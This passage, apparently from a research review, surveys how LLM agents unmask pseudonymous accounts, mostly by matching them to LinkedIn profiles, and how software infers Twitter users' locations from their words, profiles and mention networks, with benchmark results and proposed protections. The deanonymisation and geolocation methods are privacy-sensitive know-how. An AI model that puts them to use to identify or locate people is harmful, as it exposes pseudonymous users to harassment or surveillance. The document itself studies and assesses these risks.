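Real platforms have far more than 89,000 users, so Lermen and colleagues measured how recall falls as the pool grows. These figures are for the LinkedIn test at 90% precision, and the last two rows are extrapolations.

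| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million | 27.4% | 0% |

The extrapolations come from a straight line fitted to the measured values:

$$\text{recall} = 98.35 - 8.88 \log_{10} N,$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and recall is in percent. Each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. A similar line for the Reddit halves gives about 35% recall with a million candidates. The estimate for a million goes only about ten times beyond the LinkedIn data, but 100 million is a thousand times beyond them, and no one has checked whether the line stays straight that far out.

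The tests so far also assumed that every target had a match in the pool. In practice, an account's owner may have no LinkedIn page at all. If $\pi$ is the share of targets that do have a match, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + \pi\,\text{FMR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPIR}}.$$

TPR is recall, the share of matchable targets the system names correctly. FMR is the share of matchable targets it names as the wrong person, and FPIR is the share of unmatchable targets for whom it names anyone. If these rates are 48%, 5% and 5%, precision is 91% when every target has a match, 83% when half do, and 9% when one in 100 does.

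The system can compensate by answering only when it is more confident. Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit profiles without a match and calculated recall at 90% precision for different values of $\pi$. As matches became rarer, recall levelled off at about 9%, even when only one profile in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that the method would still find some people when matches are extremely rare.

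The test by Lermen and colleagues is too small to support an estimate of 9% recall at 90% precision when only one profile in 10,000 has a match. That precision would require the system to name someone for no more than about one in a million profiles without a match, and a test with 5,000 such profiles can't measure so low a rate. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which the system named nobody for any of the 5,000, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 5,000. At that rate, only about 1.5% of the system's answers would be right. If one profile in 100 had a match, more than half would be right even in this worst case, so conclusions about that case are much safer. Lermen and colleagues warn that their estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

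### Does practical obscurity still protect anyone?

Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer holds and that a pseudonym gives no meaningful protection. But they acknowledge that their targets were probably easier to find than the average pseudonymous user. The Reddit users in the year-gap test, for instance, had written at least 200 comments over at least three years. A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong asked whether the results would hold for people trying to stay anonymous. Nobody has tested this, because the researchers did not try to unmask any truly pseudonymous account on Hacker News or Reddit, for ethical reasons.

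They argue that the bias affects recall but not the rate of wrong guesses, since a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about an ordinary user. Wen and Li's results allow a rough check. Averaged over the model configurations, 51% of professors received a correct high-confidence name, and 90% of the high-confidence names for professors were right. For actors, the figures were 6% and 48%. Both groups therefore received about six wrong names per 100 people, which supports the argument. But when people are harder to find, there are fewer correct names, so wrong ones make up a larger share of the confident names, about half for actors compared with a tenth for professors.

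In The Verge's *AI tools can unmask anonymous accounts* (Hart, 2026), Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says that such systems are still far less capable than humans and that the experiments used carefully curated data. Rocher worries that people will conclude that "privacy is dead", and points out that the inventor of Bitcoin, known only as Satoshi Nakamoto, is still unidentified. Daniel Paleka, who worked on the study with Lermen, agrees that a human investigator could have found everything the models found. Paleka thinks the new development is that the whole process runs automatically and cheaply. In CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, Paleka says that anyone who relies on nobody spending hours to identify them has lost that protection.

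Rocher and Paleka are mostly discussing different people. Years of human effort have failed to identify the inventor of Bitcoin, so making that effort cheaper changes little. Practical obscurity protected people whom nobody thought worth the effort of identifying, but at a few dollars per correct name, cost is no longer a deterrent. The study supports that claim for people who post freely about their work and have a detailed public profile. Its evidence is much weaker for people who reveal little, as the 3.1% recall for users with one shared film suggests.

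Older records may be at risk too. Ko and colleagues gave a web-searching agent search histories that AOL had released in 2006 with the names removed. The researchers picked 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and for ten of them (25%) the agent produced a name that the researchers could corroborate from public sources. These people had never linked their searches to their names. Because the histories were chosen for their clues, 25% is not an estimate for AOL users in general.

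### Proposed protections

Lermen and colleagues consider restricting access to data the most effective short-term measure. Platforms could limit how fast outsiders can download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. This would make large-scale matching harder but would do little to protect a single target, whose posts anyone can read.

AI companies could monitor for misuse and train models to refuse. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because summarising profiles and ranking candidates look like ordinary work, and companies can't monitor open-weight models that people run themselves. Instructions to protect privacy can also make models worse at their assigned tasks. When Ko and colleagues told Claude 4.5 not to link records to people, its success rate at finding a named target in anonymised data fell from 98% to 3%, but its task-completion score also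 fell, from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5's task-completion score fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.82.

Wen and Li found that such an instruction reduced the average accuracy of 12 model configurations from 75.1% to 21.6% on 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved before. But in 37% of the cases in which a model withheld the name, its searches had already found the name, and 58% of these answers still described the person in detail.

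Organisations that publish interviews or posts can edit the text first to make people harder to identify. Removing names with standard software lowered the average accuracy only to 62.0%, because an unusual combination of job, project and dates identifies someone even without names. Replacing such details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2% but made the record untrue.

Lermen and colleagues recommend that users ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. Such a team could probably identify Kit, because Halifax, history teaching and the viola each fit many people, but few people fit all three.

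## Locating Twitter users from their words

Kit's profile contains the name Halifax, but software that reads only Kit's posts would have to infer the city from mentions of a ferry, a boardwalk and Dartmouth, because the posts never name it. Researchers have tested such software since about 2010, mostly on the same few collections of Twitter users, which makes it possible to compare programs built years apart.

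### Why words give places away

Looking up the place names in users' tweets is a poor way to locate them. Han, Cook and Baldwin (2014), in *Text-Based Twitter User Geolocation Prediction*, sent the tweets of 10,000 North American users to Yahoo! Placemaker, a service that found places mentioned in text. It placed 15.0% of the users within 161 km of home, compared with 30.8% for a naive Bayes classifier that counted every word and 6.2% for answering "Los Angeles" every time. Many users never name their city, or they write "philly" or "melbo". Place names are also ambiguous, a weakness that *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* lists too. Kit's "Dartmouth" could be a port in Devon or a college in New Hampshire.

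Other words help as much. People in Pittsburgh use "yinz" for the plural "you", and people in Philadelphia call a submarine sandwich a "hoagie". Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *A Neural Model for User Geolocation and Lexical Dialectology*, trained a network on tweets and listed the words whose vectors were closest to each city's name. The lists included "mets", "soho" and "mta" (the transit authority) for New York, "ucla" and "ralphs" (a supermarket chain) for Los Angeles, and "phillies" and the slang word "jawn" for Philadelphia.

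Salehi, Hovy and colleagues (2017), in *Huntsville, hospitals, and hockey teams*, compared nine kinds of names by how widely their mentions were scattered. For each name they computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of its mentions that came from city $i$. If four tweets with "CMU" come from Pittsburgh and one from San Francisco, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If "IBM" appears once in each of four cities, it is 2 bits, so "IBM" says less about where a user lives. Taking this together with two other measures, Salehi and colleagues found that places, facilities such as theatres, and sports teams were the most revealing. Companies and products were the most scattered.

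Salehi and colleagues also tested how much a classifier depends on names. Using all words, it placed 33.6% of users from around the world within 161 km. It placed 29.9% when all nine kinds of names were removed, and 17.7% using only names. They suggest that people could hide their location by avoiding revealing names, but few would probably gain much, since removing names lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than four percentage points. Their name-finding software probably missed some names in unedited tweets, so names may still account for part of the 29.9%.

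### Three shared datasets

Most of the published scores come from three benchmarks:

| | Twitter-US | Twitter-World | W-NUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | North America | World | World |
| Training users | 429,000 | 1,367,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Test users | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average tweets per test user | 83 | 32 | 10 |
| True location | Coordinates of the first geotagged tweet | Centre of a city | Centre of the nearest city |

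The first two datasets date from 2012. The third, W-NUT, is named after a workshop on noisy user-generated text that ran a contest on it in 2016. In all three, the researchers combined each user's tweets into one record and assumed that the user had a single home. They took its location from geotags, which are an imperfect guide to where people live.

Twitter-World is the hardest dataset for software that reads only tweets. Han and colleagues, who built it, kept only English tweets, which removed one of the best clues to location, since a user who writes in Indonesian probably lives in Indonesia. They labeled each user with the city that most of the user's tweets came from, although Huang and Carley describe the label as the city nearest to the first geotag.

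W-NUT's available training data has shrunk since its release. The organisers published only the IDs of the training tweets, so researchers had to download the text from Twitter. When Huang and Carley did so in 2017, data for about a quarter of the training users was no longer available, leaving 742,000 users.

### Location-indicative words

Han and colleagues call words such as "yinz" location-indicative. Some of these words are used mainly in one city, while others, such as "ferry", "tram" and "Chinatown", are common to several cities and become useful in combination. Many cities have a street or suburb called Brunswick, but a user who writes "Brunswick", "tram" and "Flinders" probably lives in Melbourne. "Ferry", "boardwalk" and "Dartmouth" could point to Halifax. Words such as "today" and "twitter" are used everywhere and only add noise.

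To separate the useful words from the rest, Han and colleagues compared twelve scoring methods. One of the best was information gain ratio. Information gain measures how much less uncertain a user's city becomes once one knows whether the user writes a given word $w$. The ratio then divides this by the uncertainty about whether a user writes the word at all:

$$IG(w) = H(c) - H(c \mid w), \qquad IGR(w) = \frac{IG(w)}{-P(w)\log P(w) - P(\bar{w})\log P(\bar{w})}.$$

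Here $H(c)$ is the entropy over cities, $P(w)$ is the probability that the word is present, and $P(\bar{w})$ is the probability that it is absent.

Suppose a dataset has 100 users in each of Pittsburgh, Philadelphia, Seattle and New York. Twenty users in Pittsburgh write "yinz", 40 in Seattle and 40 in New York write "ferry", and half the users in every city write "today". Without any word information, the uncertainty about a user's city is 2 bits. It is 1 bit for the 80 users who write "ferry", since they are equally likely to be in Seattle or New York, and 1.95 bits for the other 320. The weighted average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.95 = 1.76 bits, so knowing whether a user writes "ferry" reduces the uncertainty by 0.24 bits, which is the word's information gain.

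| Word | Information gain | Divided by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yinz | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| ferry | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| today | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Ferry" has the larger information gain because more people write it, but "yinz" ranks first by gain ratio because, though rare, it identifies the user's location whenever it occurs.

On Twitter-US, Han and colleagues dropped the 12% of words with the lowest ratios. This raised the share of users that Naive Bayes placed within 161 km of their actual location from 30.8% to 45.0%, and cut the median error from 571 km to 260 km. On Twitter-World, the share placed within 161 km rose from 20.0% to 26.2%, but the share placed in the right country fell from 80.7% to 68.4%.

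Extra text helped much more on Twitter-World. The benchmark contains only geotagged tweets, about nine per user. When Han and colleagues added the same users' other tweets, the average rose to about 140 and Acc@161 rose from 26.2% to 49.2%. The extra tweets were no more revealing than the geotagged ones, and gave slightly worse results when cut to the same number of words (24.8% compared with 25.8%).

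### Cities, grid cells or coordinates

Software can choose a home location from a list of places, which researchers call classification, or calculate a latitude and longitude, which they call regression. Regression usually minimises the squared distance to the true location, which causes errors when a text fits two places. In *Continuous Representation of Location for Geolocation and Lexical Dialectology*, Rahimi, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) give the example of Norwalk, the name of one city in California and another in Connecticut. If a user mentions Norwalk, regression would place them between the two, in the middle of the United States.

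The two Halifaxes cause the same problem. Suppose that 70% of the people who write like Kit live in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and 30% in Halifax, Yorkshire. The point that minimizes the expected squared error is in the Atlantic, more than 1,000 km from either town. A classifier would choose Nova Scotia and be right 70% of the time.

Classification requires a fixed list of possible locations, and Han and colleagues used cities. They merged each city into any larger one within 50 km in the same region and dropped those with fewer than 100,000 people, which left 3,709 worldwide. This list works poorly for rural users. For 11.4% of the Twitter-US test users, no listed city lay within 50 km of home, so the researchers counted every guess about them as wrong when measuring city accuracy.

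Other researchers divide the map into cells. If the cells are equal squares, some contain millions of people while remote ones are almost empty, so many programs use a k-d tree, which keeps splitting the map until each cell holds about the same number of users. In *pigeo*, a free geolocation tool by Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), the k-d tree produces many small cells around New York and a few huge ones in places like the Sahara.

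Small cells allow precise answers, but each has fewer users to learn from. Large cells are easier to tell apart, but a correct answer may still cover all of Wyoming. Fornaciari and Hovy (2019), in *Identifying Linguistic Areas for Geolocation*, tested the trade-off by replacing grid cells with towns. They grouped users who lived within a set distance of each other, replaced each group by its centre, and repeated this until no more groups merged. Each group then took the name of the nearest town with at least 15,000 people. The same convolutional network scored as follows on Twitter-US:

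| Labels | Number of labels | Exact label right | Acc@161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | 256 | 26.2% | 55.3% |
| Towns, grouping distance 11 km | 1,554 | 44.0% | 59.8% |
| Towns, grouping distance 28 km | 914 | 49.1% | 60.4% |
| Towns, grouping distance 56 km | 418 | 54.7% | 58.6% |

Among the three sets of towns, shorter lists made the exact label easier to guess but hardly changed Acc@161. The 256 grid cells were the shortest list but did worst on both measures. Several cells covered the Washington area, so the software could choose the right city but the wrong cell. Accuracy therefore depends on where the borders run as well as on how large the areas are.

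A mixture density network is a compromise between classification and regression. Its output is a probability for every point on the map, built from $K$ bell-shaped hills:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, \mathcal{N}\big(y \mid \mu_k(x), \Sigma_k(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a text, $y$ is a point, and hill $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and weight $\pi_k$. Kit's posts might produce one hill over Nova Scotia with a weight of 0.7 and one over Yorkshire with a weight of 0.3. The software returns the centre of the strongest hill, and the other hills show how uncertain that estimate is. Rahimi and colleagues found that this method beat ordinary regression and performed nearly as well as classification.

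### Guessing the country first

Guessing a user's country is much easier than guessing the city. Huang and Carley's location network therefore estimates the country first and uses that estimate to help choose the city.

The network handles tweets much as their later identity classifier does, with word and letter vectors, a Bi-LSTM and attention, to get one vector per tweet. Transformer layers then compare these vectors with each other. One set of layers prepares them for the country guess and another for the city guess. The network turns the first into a probability for each country, $P_{co}$, and computes the city probabilities as

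$$P_{ci} = \text{softmax}\big(W_{ci}F_{ci} + b_{ci} + \lambda P_{co}\,\text{Bias}\big).$$

The expression $W_{ci}F_{ci} + b_{ci}$ gives each city a score based on the text. Bias is a table with a row for each country and a column for each city, where an entry is 0 if the city is in that country and −1 if it is not. The last term lowers a city's score by $\lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the city's country.

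Suppose the network gives Canada a probability of 0.7 and Britain 0.3, and the two Halifaxes have equal scores from the text. If $\lambda$ is 3, the penalty lowers the Canadian Halifax's score by 0.9 and the British one's by 2.1. A softmax over the two then gives the Canadian city a probability of 77%. If $\lambda$ is 1, its starting value, the Canadian city gets 60%. The network learns $\lambda$ in training, and enough Yorkshire words could still outweigh the penalty.

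Earlier hierarchical programs trained a separate classifier for each country, which takes longer and leaves small countries with few examples. Huang and Carley trained everything together by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\big(\log P_{\text{right city}} + \alpha \log P_{\text{right country}}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the country counts. For Twitter-US they used states and provinces instead of countries.

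To measure the effect, Huang and Carley raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 20 on W-NUT, using only tweets. Among the users whose city the network got wrong, the share also placed in the wrong country fell from 26.2% to 23.1%. Since the network gets the city wrong for about 63% of users, the share of all users placed in the wrong country fell from roughly 16.5% to 14.5%. The main results used an $\alpha$ of 1, which gave a mean error of 1,289 km and a city accuracy of 37.3%. A network trained without the country labels had a mean error of 1,399 km and an accuracy of 36.7%. Removing the letter vectors had a slightly larger effect, with a mean error of 1,430 km and an accuracy of 36.3%.

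### Scores on words alone

The table compares five programs that used only the text of tweets. The grid classifier is by Wing and Baldridge, and the logistic regression comes from *Exploiting Text and Network Context for Geolocation of Social Media Users* (2015).

| Model | US Acc@161 | US median | US mean | World Acc@161 | World median | World mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid classifier, 2014 | 49.2% | 171 km | 704 km | 32.7% | 490 km | 1,715 km |
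| Logistic regression, 2015 | 50% | 159 km | 686 km | 32% | 530 km | 1,724 km |
| Neural network on word counts, 2017 | 55% | 91 km | 581 km | 36% | 373 km | 1,417 km |
| Convolutional network with town labels, 2019 | 60.4% | 40 km | 537 km | 39.9% | 299 km | 1,269 km |
| Hierarchical network, 2019 | 57.1% | 90 km | 517 km | 40.1% | 299 km | 1,048 km |

The town-label row uses the 28 km grouping distance. Fornaciari and Hovy moved each user's true location to the centre of the assigned town, which makes their median error on Twitter-US look better than it would if measured from the original coordinates. This change should hardly affect Acc@161.

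Over five years, the share of users placed within 161 km of their true location rose by 8 to 11 percentage points on Twitter-US and by about 7 on Twitter-World. About 60% of Twitter-World users were still placed farther away than that. The hierarchical network's main advantage is its low mean error, which fits its design, since avoiding the wrong country prevents the largest errors.

The 2017 network by Rahimi and colleagues had its highest median error in states with little training data, such as Maine, Montana and Kansas. The researchers also read 50 of its 1,000 worst guesses, and most of these placed people from the eastern United States in the West, particularly in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

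These scores depend as much on how much text the benchmark provides for each user as on the model. In 2014, Han and colleagues' naive Bayes classifier reached 49.2% on Twitter-World's users when given all of each user's tweets, more than the 2019 networks reached with geotagged tweets alone. A user with a long public history is therefore easier to locate than the table suggests.

Some published accuracy figures for Twitter-World are not comparable because they come from a larger version of the dataset. Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin (2015), in *Twitter User Geolocation Using a Unified Text and Network Prediction Model*, report 63% for logistic regression, about twice the 32% in the table. Two years later they explained in a footnote that the 2015 figures came from a larger dataset. The description of *pigeo* gives the size of this extended version as 188 million tweets, some of them in languages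 other than English. Comparing the 63% with the 40.1% from 2019 would wrongly suggest that the software had got worse.

### What profiles and mentions add

Huang and Carley ran their network with and without profile data and the mention network. The table shows Acc@161:

| Inputs | Twitter-US | Twitter-World | W-NUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 57.1% | 40.1% | 52.9% |
| Tweets and profile | 61.1% | 56.4% | 73.1% |
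| Tweets and mention network | 70.8% | 58.9% | 53.3% |
| All three | 72.7% | 68.4% | 73.4% |

Many people write their city in their profile's location field, so a program that scores 73% using that field may have inferred very little.

The profile helped least on Twitter-US, partly because Huang and Carley could get profiles for only 53% of its users. They collected these profiles in February 2019, years after the tweets were posted, when Twitter no longer supplied time zones. They had profiles for 67% of Twitter-World users and all W-NUT users.

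The mention network raised the score by 14 points on Twitter-US and 19 on Twitter-World but had almost no effect on W-NUT. Huang and Carley do not explain this. One possible reason is that W-NUT's test users average only ten tweets each, which leaves few mentions.

*A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation* (2019) covers eleven systems that five teams submitted to the 2016 contest. The top two already combined tweets with users' declared locations, time zones and other features. One submission used only tweets.

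### How a median error can be 0 km

With profile data, Huang and Carley's network has a median error of 0 km on W-NUT because it predicts the right city for 57.2% of users. W-NUT gives the centre of the nearest city as each user's true location, and the network also predicts a city centre, so the error is exactly zero whenever the city is right. A median of 0 km therefore does not mean that the network finds people's homes.

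For example, errors of 0, 0, 0, 240 and 4,450 km have a median of 0 km and a mean of 938 km. The network's actual mean error was 573 km. On Twitter-US the true locations are coordinates, so even a prediction of the correct city is usually a few kilometres off.

The median errors published for W-NUT may not all have been measured the same way. The best entry in the 2016 contest named the right city for 52.6% of users, but its published median error is 21.7 km. If the organisers had measured from city centres, the median would be zero, because more than half the predictions were correct. They probably used the users' own coordinates.

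### Celebrities in the mention network

Rahimi and colleagues' 2015 program starts with users with known locations and repeatedly passes those locations to their neighbours in the mention network.

Links through famous accounts are poor evidence of location, since most people who mention Barack Obama do not live in Washington. Famous accounts also create a very large number of links, because $n$ people who mention the same account form $n(n-1)/2$ linked pairs, or about 50 million pairs for 10,000 people.

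Rahimi and colleagues therefore removed celebrities, which they defined as accounts that more than a set number of users had mentioned. On Twitter-US the limit was 15, which cut the links from about 1 billion to 5 million. On Twitter-World it was 5, which cut them from 40 billion to 10 million. Without this step the program could not process either dataset. It could process GeoText, an older set of 9,500 American users, with or without this step, and there removing celebrities reduced the median error from 146 km to 76 km and raised Acc@161 from 50% to 56%.

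A limit of five removes many accounts besides those of celebrities. If six customers of the violin repairer @fennwick_strings were in the dataset, the program would discard the account, which is a useful clue to their location. Rahimi and colleagues suggest that later versions should distinguish accounts known everywhere from those known locally. Huang and Carley's limit of ten mentions has the same weakness. They kept people above the limit in the dataset but set their network input to zero, so the software had to locate public figures from their posts and profiles alone.

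Network methods also fail for users who have no links to anyone with a known location. According to the description of *pigeo*, more than 30% of users have no such links when a method connects two people only if they have mentioned each other. Text can fill this gap. On Twitter-US, the 2015 program placed 54% of users within 161 km using the network alone and 60% when it added a guess from each user's words. The mean error fell from 705 km to 529 km.

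### BERT and later work

BERT can read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, far fewer than a long-standing user has written. *Predicting the Geolocation of Tweets Using transformer models on Customized Data* (Lutsai and Lampert, 2023) therefore mainly predicts where single tweets came from. BERT summarises each tweet as 768 numbers, and a final layer turns these into five candidate points, each with a weight and a spread. Together these form a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, like the one Rahimi and colleagues used.

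In training, each candidate contributes a penalty of

$$\frac{D^2}{2\sigma} + \log(2\pi\sigma),$$

where $D$ is its distance from the true point in degrees and $\sigma$ is its spread. A wide spread softens the penalty for a bad guess but costs something in itself. For a candidate two degrees off, the penalty is 3.8 with a spread of 1, 3.5 with a spread of 2 and 4.2 with a spread of 8. The model therefore does best when its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. Lutsai and Lampert averaged this penalty with the squared distance.

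They tested the model on 300,000 tweets from 2020 to 2022, in 63 languages:

| Input | Candidates | Median error | Mean error | Acc@161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 1 | 153 km | 1,881 km | 50.5% |
| Tweet alone | 5 | 136 km | 1,845 km | 51.5% |
| Tweet and profile text | 5 | 29 km | 551 km | 79.0% |

Allowing five candidates instead of one made little difference, but adding the user's name, description and declared location greatly improved accuracy. Lutsai and Lampert also trained a model only on tweets from Britain, France and Canada. With profile text, its median error was 3.7 km, and it placed 96% of tweets within 161 km.

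The 2023 model's score of 51.5% from one tweet is not comparable to the 40% that the 2019 networks reached from a user's whole record in Twitter-World. The 2023 model could use a tweet's language as a clue, and it predicted where the tweet came from, not the user's home. Bots may also have raised its score. Lutsai and Lampert estimate that bots such as weather services posted up to 20% of the geotagged tweets in their collection, and their paper is inconsistent about whether the test set included them.

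Larger language models have not clearly improved on specialised systems in this kind of training either. Savarro, Zago and Zoia (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Geolocate Linguistic Variations in Social Media Posts*, fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on tweets in Italian dialects and regional Italian. The best had an average error of 103 km and a macro-F1 of 0.54 for naming the region, compared with 98 km and 0.66 for the best system in a 2023 contest on the same data. The researchers had to compress their models to fit on a single 16 GB graphics card, so their results are probably not the best that such models can do.

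No results on Twitter-US, Twitter-World or W-NUT appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Recent studies that locate users tend to start with the profile and turn to the posts only when the profile fails. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, used X users' declared locations first, then their posts, then their friends, and found a location for about 80% of them.

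*Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) assigned a US state to 63,951 (34%) of 190,445 users of Truth Social, the network owned by Donald Trump's media company. Profile data and other metadata supplied 52,918 of these locations, friends 8,451, usernames 1,772, and the words of the posts only 810. The last number is small partly because the researchers preferred metadata wherever it existed. They also trusted the words less, giving metadata a confidence of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, phrases in posts that suggested a location 0.6, and counts of the places a user mentioned 0.2.

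## How location estimates hold up outside their benchmarks

The Twitter-US, Twitter-World and W-NUT benchmarks test software only on users who geotag their posts. Software used to map an epidemic or check a single account also has to handle users who never geotag and posts written after its training ended.

### Nine network methods on the same data

By 2014, several research groups had reported that they could place most Twitter posts within tens of kilometres by looking at whom users interacted with. Their tests were too different for the results to be compared. The networks ranged from 24,700 users to 110.9 million, and in four of nine cases the researchers already knew every user's home. For *Geolocation Prediction in Twitter Using Social Networks* (2015), Jurgens, Finnethy and colleagues re-implemented nine published methods and ran them on the same data.

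The study used a 10% sample of all tweets from August 2014 and linked two users if each had mentioned the other. Kit's tweet thanking the violin repairer @fennwick_strings would therefore create a link only if the repairer had also mentioned Kit. The network had 15.2 million users. The ground truth came from the 402,009 users (2.6%) who had at least five geotagged tweets within 15 km of each other. The study hid the locations of a fifth of these users at a time and had each method estimate them.

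Jurgens and colleagues found each user's largest error across all their posts, then took the median across users. A user whose posts lie 4, 9 and 310 km from their estimated location has an error of 310 km under this measure, so it is stricter than the median error used on the benchmarks. They also ran a baseline that gives each user the location of a randomly chosen contact.

| Method | Homes known in the original test | Median of users' largest errors | Users placed |
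|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest city among contacts | 40.3% | 57 km | 13.1% |
| Central point of contacts, weighted by how often they interact, several passes | 11.1% | 61 km | 60.6% |
| Contact's location that best explains the user's links | 25.0% | 72 km | 22.3% |
| The same, with the most informative contacts first | 100% | 75 km | 22.3% |
| Central point of contacts, several passes | 5.3% | 102 km | 65.7% |
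| Best-explaining location, weighted by shared contacts, several passes | 22.5% | 127 km | 60.9% |
| *Random contact* | n/a | 183 km | 65.7% |
| Topic model of links and place names | 100% | 4,312 km | 61.7% |
| Support vector machine that picks a city | 100% | 6,943 km | 78.8% |
| Repeated updates from contacts and place names | 100% | 7,739 km | 78.8% |

Six methods beat the random contact, and three were off by thousands of kilometres. All three had originally been tested on networks where every user's home was known. The method with the 75 km error had been too, so a method tested under unrealistic conditions isn't always bad. The three also needed changes to run on 15 million users. For example, the support vector machine came from a study of British users, and Jurgens and colleagues had to simplify it and limit it to the 5,000 most common places, which partly explains its failure.

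Methods that make several passes place far more users than single-pass methods. Suppose Kit exchanges mentions with one colleague who never geotags, and that colleague exchanges mentions with three people known to live in Halifax. A single pass can place the colleague but not Kit. A second pass treats the colleague's inferred home as known and places Kit too. The best multi-pass method's largest error was only 4 km greater than that of the most accurate single-pass method, and it placed more than four times as many users.

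These error figures cover only users with a stable, geotagged home. Nobody knows how accurate the guesses are for the millions of other users whom the methods placed.

### How quickly a trained model ages

Jurgens and colleagues then trained each method on all of August and used it to estimate locations for tweets from each day of September, about 41.7 million a day. Over those 30 days, coverage (the share of tweets a method could place) fell by between 14.6% and 25.8%, depending on the method. They estimate that in the best case a method loses half its coverage in about four months. At the fastest rate of decline, a method would lose half in a little over two months. Both figures extrapolate from a single month.

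Accuracy hardly changed. On the scale Jurgens and colleagues used, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards small errors, the methods' scores changed by between +0.8% and −9.4%. Coverage fell because some users joined or became active after training and so were not in the network. An ageing model therefore gives estimates less often, but they are not much more likely to be wrong. A month is too short to show what happens when many users have moved house.

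### What the profile's location field is worth

Profile fields seem an easy source of additional ground truth. Jurgens and colleagues matched them against lists of place names, accepting entries of the form "City, State" or "City, Country", and a city alone if its name was unambiguous. An entry like "the other Halifax" would not match. The matches located 515,653 users (3.4%), about 30% more than the geotags did.

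Jurgens and colleagues found that training on these locations instead of geotags made nearly every method worse when they scored the guesses against geotags. The best multi-pass method's error rose from 61 to 251 km, and the share of users it placed fell from 60.6% to 55.6%. A better list of place names, which took seven months to collect from Google's mapping service, reduced the error to 171 km. The exception was the method that picks the most common city among a user's contacts. Its error fell to 28 km with the first list, but it placed only 1.4% of users.

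Language models can read far more of these entries. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1,606,270 Twitter users who posted about ChatGPT in the two months after its launch. Of these, 1,080,332 had filled in the location field, and GPT-4o mini assigned a country to 715,890, or 45% of all users. Assigning a country is much easier than finding a city.

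In a hand-checked sample, 96.4% of the assigned countries matched what users had written in the location field. When the checkers used the whole profile to judge where users were really from, accuracy was 82.65%. So the model usually interpreted the field correctly, and most of the errors in the second check came from what users had written there. The second check also relies on what users disclose, so it would miss a consistent lie.

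In a 2011 study by Hecht and others, cited by Mourad, Scholer and their co-authors, more than a third of Twitter users gave no real location, and many entered something fake or sarcastic.

### Big cities and the languages spoken in them

Fewer than 1% of tweets carry a geotag, and the users who geotag are not a representative sample. Jurgens and colleagues' rule also excludes anyone who travels a lot, because it counts a home only if the user's geotagged posts cluster around it. Most of the remaining users live in large cities, which affects the scores.

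In 2017, Mourad, Scholer and Sanderson, in *Language Influences on Tweeter Geolocation*, rebuilt the naive Bayes classifier of Han and colleagues and trained it separately for 13 languages. Earlier researchers had suggested that users of some languages were easier to locate because those languages cover a smaller area. Mourad and colleagues found that the most important factor was how unevenly a language's users are spread across cities. Accuracy was lower for languages whose users were spread more evenly. The correlation between accuracy and entropy, their measure of evenness, was −0.87 in their 2011–12 collection and −0.69 in a second collection from 2014.

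The size of the effect depends on how one averages. Suppose 60 of 100 users live in Istanbul and ten in each of four other Turkish cities, and the software answers "Istanbul" every time. Averaged per user, it is right 60% of the time. Averaged per city, its precision is 60% for Istanbul and zero for the other four, or 12%. These are the results from the 2011–12 collection:

| Language | Classifier, per user | Always the commonest city, per user | Classifier, per city |
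|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 2% | 4.7% |
| Spanish | 29% | 12% | 2.7% |
| Indonesian | 40% | 27% | 7.9% |
| Thai | 43% | 32% | 26.7% |
| Turkish | 54% | 54% | 2.7% |
| Russian | 33% | 34% | 0.6% |

The classifier's best score, 54% for Turkish, is no better than always guessing the most common city. For Russian, it does slightly worse than always guessing Moscow, and its average precision per city is 0.6%. It beats guessing the most common city by the widest ratio in English, although English looks like the hardest language. Accuracy on Russian fell to 9% in the 2014 collection, so a language's rank can depend on whose tweets researchers collected.

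The system that ranks first can change depending on whether scores are averaged per user or per place. Mourad, Scholer and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Did You Locate Me?*, compared fifteen systems, including the eleven W-NUT contest entries. For the contest entries, they computed precision, recall and F1 for cities and for countries, averaging each score both ways. In all six comparisons, the system that came first per user was not first per place. The contest entry that used only tweets named the right city for 22.5% of users, but its F1 averaged over cities was only 5.3%. The best entry per user, which also used profile data, fell from 53.7% to 45.4% on F1 when scores were averaged per place.

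Programs that guess a user's country have the same weakness. On a separate set of English tweets, guessing the most common country every time was correct for 52.3% of users. Two of the four programs that Mourad and colleagues trained on that set did worse, at 44.6% and 31.5%.

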